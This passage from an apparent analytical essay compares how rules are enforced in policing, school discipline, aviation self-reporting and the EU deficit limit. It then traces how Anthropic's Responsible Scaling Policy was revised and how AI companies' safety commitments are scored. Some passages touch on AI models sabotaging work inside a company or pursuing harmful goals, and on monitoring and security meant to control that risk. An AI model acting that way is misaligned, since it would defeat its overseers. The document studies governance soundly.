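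Kelling and William Sousa calculated in 2001 that the city had one fewer violent crime for about every 28 extra arrests of this kind. But Harcourt and Ludwig (2006), in an article also titled *Broken Windows*, used the same kind of data and found that the police had made the most arrests in the precincts where violence had risen most during the crack cocaine epidemic of the 1980s. Violence was likely to fall furthest in those precincts once the epidemic passed, whatever the police did. After Harcourt and Ludwig accounted for each precinct's earlier crime, social conditions and police numbers, the estimated effect of the arrests shrank by about 90 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

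Harcourt and Ludwig also used a housing experiment in five cities, which gave randomly chosen families from disorderly public housing the chance to move somewhere better. On balance, moving did not make them commit fewer crimes. Wilson and Kelling replied in The American Interest that their theory concerned crime rates in places, and that nobody should expect moving to change a person's character within a few years. Their objection seems fair, and the experiment also didn't isolate the effect of disorder, because the families' new neighbours were richer too.

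In December 2014, after a gunman killed two New York police officers and the police fell out with the mayor, officers sharply reduced arrests and summonses for minor offences for several weeks. Christopher Sullivan and Zachary O'Keeffe found in *Evidence that Curtailing Proactive Policing Can Reduce Major Crime* (2017) that reports of major crimes fell slightly during the slowdown. The slowdown was too short to test a theory of gradual decay, but the finding counts against the idea that serious crime depends closely on the number of minor arrests.

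Braga and colleagues provide the best overall evidence. They combined 54 tests of policing aimed at disorder, most of them in the United States, and separated two approaches. In 19 tests, police mainly made more arrests, stops and summonses for minor offences. This had no statistically significant effect on crime, although the results are compatible with anything from a small increase to a fairly large reduction. In the other 35, police worked with residents and other agencies to change the conditions behind the disorder, and the review reports a 33 percent reduction. (The underlying ratio implies that crime was about 25 percent lower in the treated areas than it would otherwise have been, which is still a large effect.)

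Problem-solving policing can include strict enforcement. In a randomised trial in Jersey City, police enforced public order aggressively while also clearing rubbish, improving street lighting and fencing vacant lots. Wilson and Kelling considered this trial the best evidence for their theory. The review is evidence against relying on punishment alone, which also did harm. In 2011, New York's police stopped pedestrians more than 680,000 times, and several analyses found racial disparities that differences in crime could not explain.

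The evidence that disorder itself causes crime is still weak. Researchers at Northeastern University (2019) found little support for the idea, and the successful police programmes may have worked by removing opportunities for crime rather than by showing that somebody cared.

### Zero tolerance in schools

American schools went further than most police departments by trying to remove discretion. The Gun-Free Schools Act of 1994 required states that wanted federal education money to make schools expel students for at least a year if they brought a gun. The law let the head of a school district modify the punishment in individual cases. But many districts adopted mandatory suspension or expulsion for much smaller offences, and some principals enforced these rules exactly as written.

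Reynolds, Skiba and Graham, members of an American Psychological Association task force, described some of the results in a 2008 article with colleagues. One girl found a small knife that her mother had packed in her lunchbox to cut an apple. She immediately gave it to her teacher, and the school expelled her for possessing a weapon. Another school expelled a teenager for talking on a mobile phone to his mother, a soldier in Iraq whom he hadn't spoken to for 30 days. Administrators often defended such decisions as unavoidable if the rule was to be fair to everybody and deter others.

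The task force found little evidence for either defence. Even under zero-tolerance policies, punishment remained inconsistent, and schools differed widely in how often they suspended students. Black students received more suspensions and expulsions than others, and neither poverty nor worse behaviour fully explained the gap. Schools that suspended more students tended to have a worse atmosphere and lower test results, even after researchers accounted for students' backgrounds. Suspended students were also more likely to misbehave and be suspended again.

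These are mostly correlations, and a chaotic school may suspend more students because it is chaotic. The task force's strongest conclusion was therefore that zero tolerance "has not been shown to improve school climate or school safety", as quoted by IIRP, an organisation that promotes alternatives to suspension. The task force recommended reserving zero tolerance for the most serious offences and matching other punishments to the seriousness of the offence.

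Later studies came closer to showing cause and effect. In 2016, Chris Curran compared American states before and after they passed zero-tolerance laws. Suspensions rose slightly, more for black students than for white students, but principals reported little improvement in behaviour. In *The School to Prison Pipeline* (2019), Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Stephen Billings and David Deming compared children from the same neighbourhoods in Charlotte, North Carolina, who were sent to different schools after a boundary change. Those who went to a noticeably stricter school were 15 to 20 percent more likely to be arrested and jailed as adults. The Vera Institute of Justice reviewed the evidence on zero tolerance and concluded that it had benefited neither adults nor young people.

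This doesn't mean every softer policy would work. In Pittsburgh, the RAND Corporation randomly assigned 22 of 44 schools to use restorative practices, in which students discuss the harm they did and how to repair it. Over two years, students in these schools lost fewer days to suspension and teachers thought the atmosphere had improved. But arrests and suspensions for violence did not fall, and academic results in the middle grades got worse.

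### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The girl with the apple knife had reported her own breach, and her classmates had good reason to stay silent if they were ever in the same position. Pilots have to choose whether to report themselves more often, because many of their mistakes cause no damage and nobody else notices them.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Many didn't want to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so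 in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who breaks a rule by mistake has ten days to send NASA a report. NASA's staff remove the names before sharing the report and send the pilot a dated receipt. If the FAA learns of the breach from another source, it can still find that the pilot committed a violation and put it on the pilot's record. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot shows the receipt and the breach was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first proven violation in five years.

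Suppose a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude faces a 30-day suspension, and the FAA notices one such mistake in twenty. A pilot who stays silent would then be suspended for an average of 1.5 days per mistake. If the FAA could use the pilot's own report as evidence, reporting would lead to the full 30 days. With the waiver, reporting removes the risk of suspension. Without it, doubling the penalty would also double the number of days a pilot avoids, on average, by staying silent.

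Danish air traffic controllers could face punishment for mistakes they reported until a 2001 law promised them confidentiality and protected them from penalties. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, they filed 980 reports in the year after the law, compared with 15 the year before. It's very unlikely that they made 65 times as many mistakes, so a regulator that relied on the earlier figure would have thought the system far safer than it was.

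The American system has collected more than two million reports. Analysts read each one and send warnings about urgent hazards, such as a confusing chart or runway marking, to whoever can fix them. Researchers and airlines can also search the anonymous reports for patterns. But people choose whether to report, and some report mainly because they suspect the FAA has already noticed their violation. The number of reports therefore can't show whether violations are becoming more or less common.

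Fatal airline accidents became much rarer in the decades after 1976. Better training and cockpit warning systems also contributed, and no study has isolated the reporting system's effect. In 2015, the FAA extended the same approach to inspections, responding to most honest mistakes with training or advice instead of penalties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the FAA had not evaluated whether this made flying safer.

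Companies can also use leniency for self-reporting to avoid a rule. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The FAA had a disclosure programme that spared airlines a penalty if they stopped the violation immediately. Southwest kept flying the aircraft for several more days, and an FAA supervisor accepted its disclosure anyway. Some of the aircraft had cracks. Two inspectors complained to Congress, and the airline eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. The FAA should have treated the continued flights as a deliberate breach, because Southwest by then knew that the aircraft had missed their inspections.

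Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there 85 times in just over three years, and that the FAA already had the data. Controllers and managers had apparently come to accept the risk, much as NASA's managers had through normalization of deviance. Protecting the people who reported it would not have been enough to change that.

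### France, Germany and the deficit limit

Governments that share the euro promised to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 percent of national income, because one country's borrowing could cause trouble for the others. Germany insisted on turning this promise into a detailed enforcement procedure, the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997. The European Commission monitored budgets and recommended action, but the Council, made up of national finance ministers, decided whether to take it. If a government kept ignoring the Council, the Council could make it deposit up to 0.5 percent of national income a year and could later turn the deposit into a fine.

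The ministers enforced the early steps against Portugal, which had a deficit of more than 4 percent in 2001. Portugal raised taxes, cut spending and used one-off measures to get below the 3 percent limit the following year. The ministers were more lenient with Germany. In January 2002, with a German election approaching, the Commission proposed an early warning because Germany's deficit was close to the limit, but the ministers dropped the proposal in February after Germany promised to do better.

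Germany and France both exceeded the limit that year and were heading for deficits of about 4 percent in 2003. The Commission concluded that neither had done enough and asked the ministers to order further cuts, the last step before sanctions. On 25 November 2003, the ministers failed to reach the necessary majority. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The ministers then put both procedures on hold in return for new promises. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain objected.

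The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled partly in its favor. The Court held that the ministers could not suspend the procedure and replace the official recommendations with a text of their own. But it refused to annul their failure to adopt the Commission's proposals, because failing to find a majority was not a decision a court could review. The ministers could therefore have achieved nearly the same result just by voting against the proposals. In December 2004, the Commission itself concluded that neither country needed further action for the time being.

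In 2005, governments revised the Pact. Previously, only a severe recession normally excused a larger deficit, the clearest case being a 2 percent fall in national income. Under the new rules, any fall in national income or a long period of very weak growth could help justify a small, temporary excess. Ministers also had to consider a longer list of circumstances and could extend deadlines after unexpected bad news. Many economists thought the old rule was badly designed because it demanded cuts in a slump and did little to make governments save during a boom. Even so, the revision looked suspicious because the most powerful offenders had helped rewrite the rule shortly after breaking it.

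Compliance improved at first. According to later revised figures, six of the twelve euro countries had exceeded the 3 percent deficit limit in at least one year by the end of 2003, but by 2007 Greece was the only clear offender. France and Germany had both left the EU's deficit procedure. Economic growth probably explains much of this improvement. The financial crisis then pushed nearly every government over the limit, and by 2011 the EU had opened procedures against 24 of its 27 members.

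The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that the exception of 2003 caused the later breaches. Mario Monti, a member of the Commission in 2003 and later Italy's prime minister, argued that nobody could expect Greece to obey after France and Germany had broken the rules. But Greece had exceeded the limit every year since joining the euro in 2001 and had hidden this with false figures. France and Germany had also broken the rule before the ministers excused them. Ireland and Spain had budget surpluses shortly before the crisis, which would have produced enormous deficits in both countries under any version of the Pact.

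The November 2003 vote mostly revealed an existing weakness, which was that the finance ministers who had to impose sanctions might soon need leniency themselves. But it probably also did some damage by confirming to every government what it could previously only suspect, that two large countries could escape sanctions together. The looser rules adopted in 2005 also made later breaches easier to excuse. In 2011, governments tightened the procedure so that some sanctions would take effect unless a large majority of ministers blocked them. In 2016, the EU found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action but set their fines at zero, and it has never fined a government for an excessive deficit.

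The 3 percent limit also gave governments a reason to disguise their borrowing. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff showed in *What Do Deficits Tell Us About Debt?* (2006) that governments subject to the Pact increasingly used transactions that added to their debt without appearing in the official deficit. The EU did not give its statistical office stronger powers to investigate national accounts until 2010, after Greece's false figures had helped start a debt crisis.

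### What separated the better results from the worse ones

| | How certain was a response? | How severe was the penalty? | Did it seem fair? | What happened to reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor arrests in New York | Much higher in some neighbourhoods than in others | Arrest and often a criminal record | Many residents thought not | Unclear |
| Zero tolerance in schools | Supposedly automatic, but very uneven | Suspension or expulsion | Often not, even to other students | Students had reason to hide mistakes |
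| Aviation reporting | Analysts read every report | None for an honest mistake reported in time | Mostly, because pilots knew the conditions in advance | Confidential systems received far more reports |
| The deficit limit | Low, especially for large countries | Potentially billions of euros, but never imposed | Smaller countries thought not | Some governments disguised their borrowing |

Harsh penalties did not reliably reduce serious violations in any of the four cases. In the EU, the size of the possible fine may even have weakened the rule, because ministers were unwilling to impose such a large fine on a country already short of money. Criminologists have long found that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Lanfear describes the evidence that this chance matters as consistent and well established.

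This suggests answering every small breach with a small penalty, which Hawaii tried with people on probation. From 2004, a judge immediately jailed anyone who missed an appointment or failed a drug test, usually for only a few days. In a randomised trial, 21 percent of people in the programme were arrested again within a year, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation. This is probably the best result for strict early enforcement in any field. But when researchers repeated the trial with about 1,500 people in four other states, they found no significant difference in new arrests. Certain punishment may help only when the people enforcing the rule are unusually committed or when offenders regard the process as fair.

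Enforcers also differ in how much they depend on offenders for information. A police officer can see someone jump over a ticket barrier, so a fine won't make that offence much harder to detect. But the FAA often learns that a pilot misread a chart only if the pilot admits it, and the EU had to rely on figures from the governments it was supposed to discipline. In such cases, punishing honest reports is likely to make offenders hide small breaches. It is safer to punish concealment and deliberate violations severely, require offenders to fix the mistakes they admit, and check independently that they have.

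## How did Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy change as its models grew stronger?

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests for dangerous abilities three days after the deadline in its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. This breach was much like the late test in the three-month example. Sixteen months later, Anthropic removed the policy's central promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It has published nine versions of the policy with a log of the changes, so outsiders can look for signs that small breaches like the late tests helped cause the removal of that promise.

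### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2, where a model might give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or show early signs that it could copy itself and operate without people.

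Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The tests had to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. It also aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so if the danger began at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at 99 units would be tested again at 396, still well short of 600. Anthropic also had to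 test every three months, because a finished model can gain abilities from further tuning and better tools.

The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its rules after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not justify such risk from its own.

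### Late and incomplete tests

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. On the same day, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, listing four ways it had fallen short of the policy's full letter. The most recent tests were three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as keeping the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. In one area, which Anthropic did not name, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic had also replaced the tasks it used to test whether a model could act on its own, without first amending the policy.

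Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk. It said the three extra days had produced better tests. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the old schedule had made teams run frequent tests instead of improving them. This supports the view that early rules are often badly designed, though doubling the interval is a large response to a three-day delay.

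The late tests were probably the least important of the four lapses, because a late test can still give the right answer, while a weak one may give the wrong answer even when it is run on time. The missing margin could also have mattered. If the alarm in the earlier example went off at 500 instead of 100, a model could pass at 499 and have its next test at 1,996, far beyond the danger level. But Anthropic said that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence, so keeping the original figure would have required a measurement that Anthropic didn't know how to make. It replaced the figure with a more general requirement.

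Anthropic's disclosure shows the value of self-reporting, since outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering most of these lapses. Outsiders did notice the change in the autonomy tests. One critic accused Anthropic of quietly turning a threshold into a mere early warning, but later withdrew the accusation.

A new footnote in the 2024 version also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. The company would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A year earlier, it had ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse.

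### Did Anthropic define the next level in time?

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the promise added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced.

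Seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and critics accused it of breaking the original promise. An employee replied that the policy was clear about which abilities would require ASL-4. The version then in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), did list them, including the ability to give substantial help to a moderately well-funded state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At least one critic apologised for missing the thresholds. But Anthropic had not yet described the ASL-4 safeguards, and said only that it planned to add more information later.

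The 2023 promise concerned abilities and the tests for them, so the missing safeguards did not break it. Anthropic reported that it had tested Opus 4 before release and ruled out the higher thresholds, so it had some tests by then. It had originally promised to have them before training began. Anthropic was presumably training the model before 31 March, while that promise was still in force, but the public evidence doesn't establish when it wrote the tests.

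A spokesperson told a journalist that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic could not change its rules whenever it wanted. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy had to propose a change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. The change counts as a revision because it went through this procedure, but it removed a duty just as that duty was about to apply.

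### Eight days before ASL-3

The ASL-3 protections consist of two standards. The deployment standard is meant to stop even persistent users from misusing a model, especially to make weapons. The security standard is meant to stop attackers such as criminals and terrorists from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic activated both for the first time on 22 May 2025.

Anthropic had narrowed the security standard on 14 May. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government, from the threats it covered. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that dangerous users were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them. It also argued that a model able to do AI research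 was dangerous mainly because it might sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without being stolen.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, doubted that the change was minor. He pointed out that an employee counted as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process the weights, which might describe much of the technical staff. Hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own employees may not be able to stop outside criminals. ASL-3 security also had to be enough until a model reached the next threshold, by which time the weights might be far more valuable to a thief. Engineers can judge security fairly well by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, but this check becomes less useful if the standard no longer covers them.

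Greenblatt conceded that the immediate stakes were fairly low. He meant low in relative terms, since he guessed that current models with no safeguards at all would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year. He did not think weaker security for Opus 4 would be a very big deal for a while, and he thought other companies' security commitments were worse. But he thought possible breaches should worry people even at this stage, particularly if the company didn't report them, which is very close to the case for early enforcement.

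Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had broken its own policy before the change, because it lowered the security standard a week before using it, which seems unnecessary if its security already met the old one. The timing is suspicious but does not prove a breach. Anthropic might have met the old standard temporarily but been unable to keep meeting it, or a late inspection might have found a gap that Anthropic covered with emergency measures. The policy also allowed interim protections if the full safeguards weren't ready. The ASL-3 requirement applied only once Anthropic had decided that it could not rule out the danger, and Greenblatt did not know whether it had made that decision before 14 May. He acknowledged these uncertainties and argued that outsiders needed more information.

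Another commenter defended late changes in principle, arguing that companies understand a risk better as it approaches, so even an unbiased company will sometimes conclude that it set the bar too high. He valued voluntary policies mainly for showing how a company is thinking, and less as binding promises. But he admitted that outsiders would struggle to tell an honest reassessment from a convenient one.

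Greenblatt replied that companies publish safety policies partly so that people can criticise them in advance. A last-minute change leaves no time for criticism, so he thought observers should regard it as somewhat bad by default, especially without a good explanation. The commenter was fairly sympathetic and suggested a public comment period before a change takes effect.

That would have been an easy way to address the objection without freezing the policy. The July 2026 version still allows Anthropic to publish a change on the day it takes effect.

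### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully replace an entry-level AI researcher. If it could, the policy would have required Anthropic to explain how it was controlling the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. But the company said that this ability was increasingly difficult to rule out, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy two weeks later.

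The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 separated what the company planned to do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic said it could not commit to the industry measures by itself. Under those measures, for instance, once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to show that even a malicious chief executive could not get significant help from a model in causing a catastrophe. For that stage, Anthropic's own plans include security research, monitoring of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour, but the company does not guarantee that these will make the models safe enough.

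Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic does not treat these goals as firm commitments. It grades its own progress on them and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. It published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, within the six-month limit.

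Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with a conditional one. The July 2026 wording applies to "highly capable" models, which can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. If Anthropic is level with a rival that lacks strong safeguards, neither condition holds, and it may continue. The 2023 promise would have required a pause in that case unless the emergency clause applied.

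Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had become too ambiguous to persuade others to act. By 2026, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they were dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and by the time such a study finished, stronger models were available. Second, Anthropic thought the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, it doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards alone, since the research organisation RAND had described its own top standard as "currently not possible".

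The ambiguity explains why thresholds did little to persuade governments and other companies. It is a weaker reason for removing one of Anthropic's own duties, because the previous policy already required the company to assume that a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

The difficulty of the safeguards is an even weaker reason, because Anthropic made the 2023 promise for cases where safeguards were not ready. A company that can't build them can still pause. But Anthropic had changed its view of pausing while others continued, which it now thought could make the world less safe by leaving the least careful developers in the lead. Karnofsky has defended this reasoning at length. Anthropic wrote that the situation the promise covered had not yet arisen, so it removed the promise because of the harm it expected from a pause, before the promise had forced it to stop.

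### Smaller revisions after the rewrite

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, sometimes making it stricter. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

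The most important change concerned the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.1, which Anthropic presented as a clarification, said AI had to double the overall rate of progress, not just researchers' productivity. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, for example, they would have to improve about 81-fold, which is two years of progress in one. Under version 3.4, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown, for example by restoring ninefold improvement in a year when models would otherwise have improved only threefold.

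Anthropic understandably wanted the threshold to mark the point at which AI progress starts to accelerate itself. But the threshold also determines when the conditional promise to delay applies and when the company must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, so a definition that is met later postpones both duties.

In Version 3.4, Anthropic also cut the group of employees entitled to read the complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. In return, it had to indicate publicly where it had removed material. Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November 2026.

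### Restraint with and without a rule

Anthropic has also held back its models several times, sometimes because its policy required it and sometimes by choice.

The ASL-3 protections in May 2025 are mostly an example of a rule working. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold and described the protections as precautionary, but its policy required them once it decided it couldn't rule the danger out. Leadership still had to make that judgement honestly, with a major release waiting. Anthropic later said the costs had been reasonable, so this case doesn't show how the company would have treated a much more expensive safeguard.

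Anthropic promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. Its policy required a similar analysis only after a model had crossed the research threshold, but Anthropic went further because it found it hard to tell whether a model had done so.

In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic appears to have chosen to restrict access on those grounds.

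On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a potentially much more expensive step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described voluntary measures that he hoped to formalise over time. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

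*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described this as a six-week delay to a release, but Amodei's own words refer to training, as does *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In another passage quoted by Johnson, Amodei said that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the systems that detect misuse. The company had also limited its own use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

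The policy permitted the training delay but does not appear to have required it. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and did not cite either of the conditions that require Anthropic to delay. He also wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would make it hard to claim a clear lead.

A six-week pause could be a significant sacrifice in such a close race, but outsiders cannot easily check how much it set Anthropic back. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, so investors did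 not seem to expect a serious loss.

The staff changes may be more convincing. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that build its models, to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, though Amodei wanted the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

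The training delay looks much like the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, since the company decided its safeguards were not good enough for the next model and waited. This counts against the fear that Anthropic would never pause after removing the promise. But under the original policy, an employee who thought the pause was ending too early could have pointed to a written list of missing safeguards. In 2026, Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the company to decide how much progress is enough.

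### Did the small changes lead to the large one?

Most of the changes were revisions, and they differ a good deal in importance:

| Date | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Tests finished three days late | Breach |
| 2024 | Some tests lacked basic techniques or the sixfold margin | Breach |
| 2024 | New autonomy tasks without an amendment to the policy | Reinterpretation |
| October 2024 | Longer test interval and new footnote about rivals | Revision |
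| March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests dropped | Revision |
| May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Revision, possibly after an undisclosed breach |
| February 2026 | General promise to pause replaced with a conditional one | Revision |
| April and July 2026 | Narrower definition of automated research | Revision, which Anthropic partly presented as clarification |
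| November 2026 | Training delay | None, because the company went beyond its rules |

None of these is clearly an exception, although the three-day delay would be one if somebody knowingly approved it in advance. Such approval is plausible because Anthropic said the extra time improved the tests.

Some evidence suggests that the early lapses made later changes easier. Anthropic said one lesson from its first year was that it needed more flexible rules, and it then loosened several. Each revision may also have taught its leaders that they could weaken a promise without much consequence. But Anthropic did not use the late tests or the insider change as precedents when it explained version 3.0. Even if it had met every deadline in 2024, it would still have had doubts about regulation, the tests and pausing on its own. The company also announced version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, whereas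 NASA came to accept O-ring damage gradually.

A common cause seems more likely. Anthropic wrote its first rules for models that did not yet exist, and the rules became harder to follow as those models arrived. It dropped the promise about ASL-4 seven weeks before it first used ASL-3, narrowed the security standard eight days before using it, and removed the general promise to pause two weeks after reporting that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This pattern fits a company that relaxes rules as they become burdensome. Learning more as a danger approaches could also explain late changes, but some of them should then have made the duties about to take effect stricter, and all three made them looser.

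Of the small changes, the footnote about rivals is the most likely to have led to a large one. In 2023, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. In 2024, it said that they might justify lower safeguards, and in 2026 it rebuilt the policy around that concern. The same competitive pressure could explain both later changes, without one having caused the other. Still, objecting to the footnote in October 2024 would have done more to protect the promise to pause than objecting to the three-day delay that Anthropic disclosed the same day.

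## Have other AI companies kept their safety commitments?

Anthropic failed to keep small promises in 2024 and removed a large one in 2026, but one company's history isn't enough to tell whether the first led to the second. If a comparison of several companies found that the ones that kept their small promises also kept their large ones, that would support claim (b), that early compliance helps observers predict later compliance.

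### What the scorecards measure

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect model weights from theft, and publish reports on what new models could and could not do.

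In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

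A low score means the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept its commitments, which doesn't prove that it broke them. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any evidence. This caveat matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero, because a detailed description of a company's defences would also help thieves.

High scores can mislead too. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them made no such models and passed automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies would have done that anyway for marketing. A company acting only in its own interest would have scored well on both, so these scores are weak evidence of commitment.

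The promises from the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check because they came with a deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of that promise. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. Four more companies signed later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no published framework in November 2025.

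A company can also meet such a deadline with a document that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The scores measure how much companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. A company that promises less can have a better record of keeping its promises, because vague promises are easier to keep and harder for anyone else to check.

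The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies, giving Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

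Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. The index's longer discussion also attributes the criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a single reviewer. These are reasons to compare the grades with what the companies wrote and did.

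### Safety reports that came late

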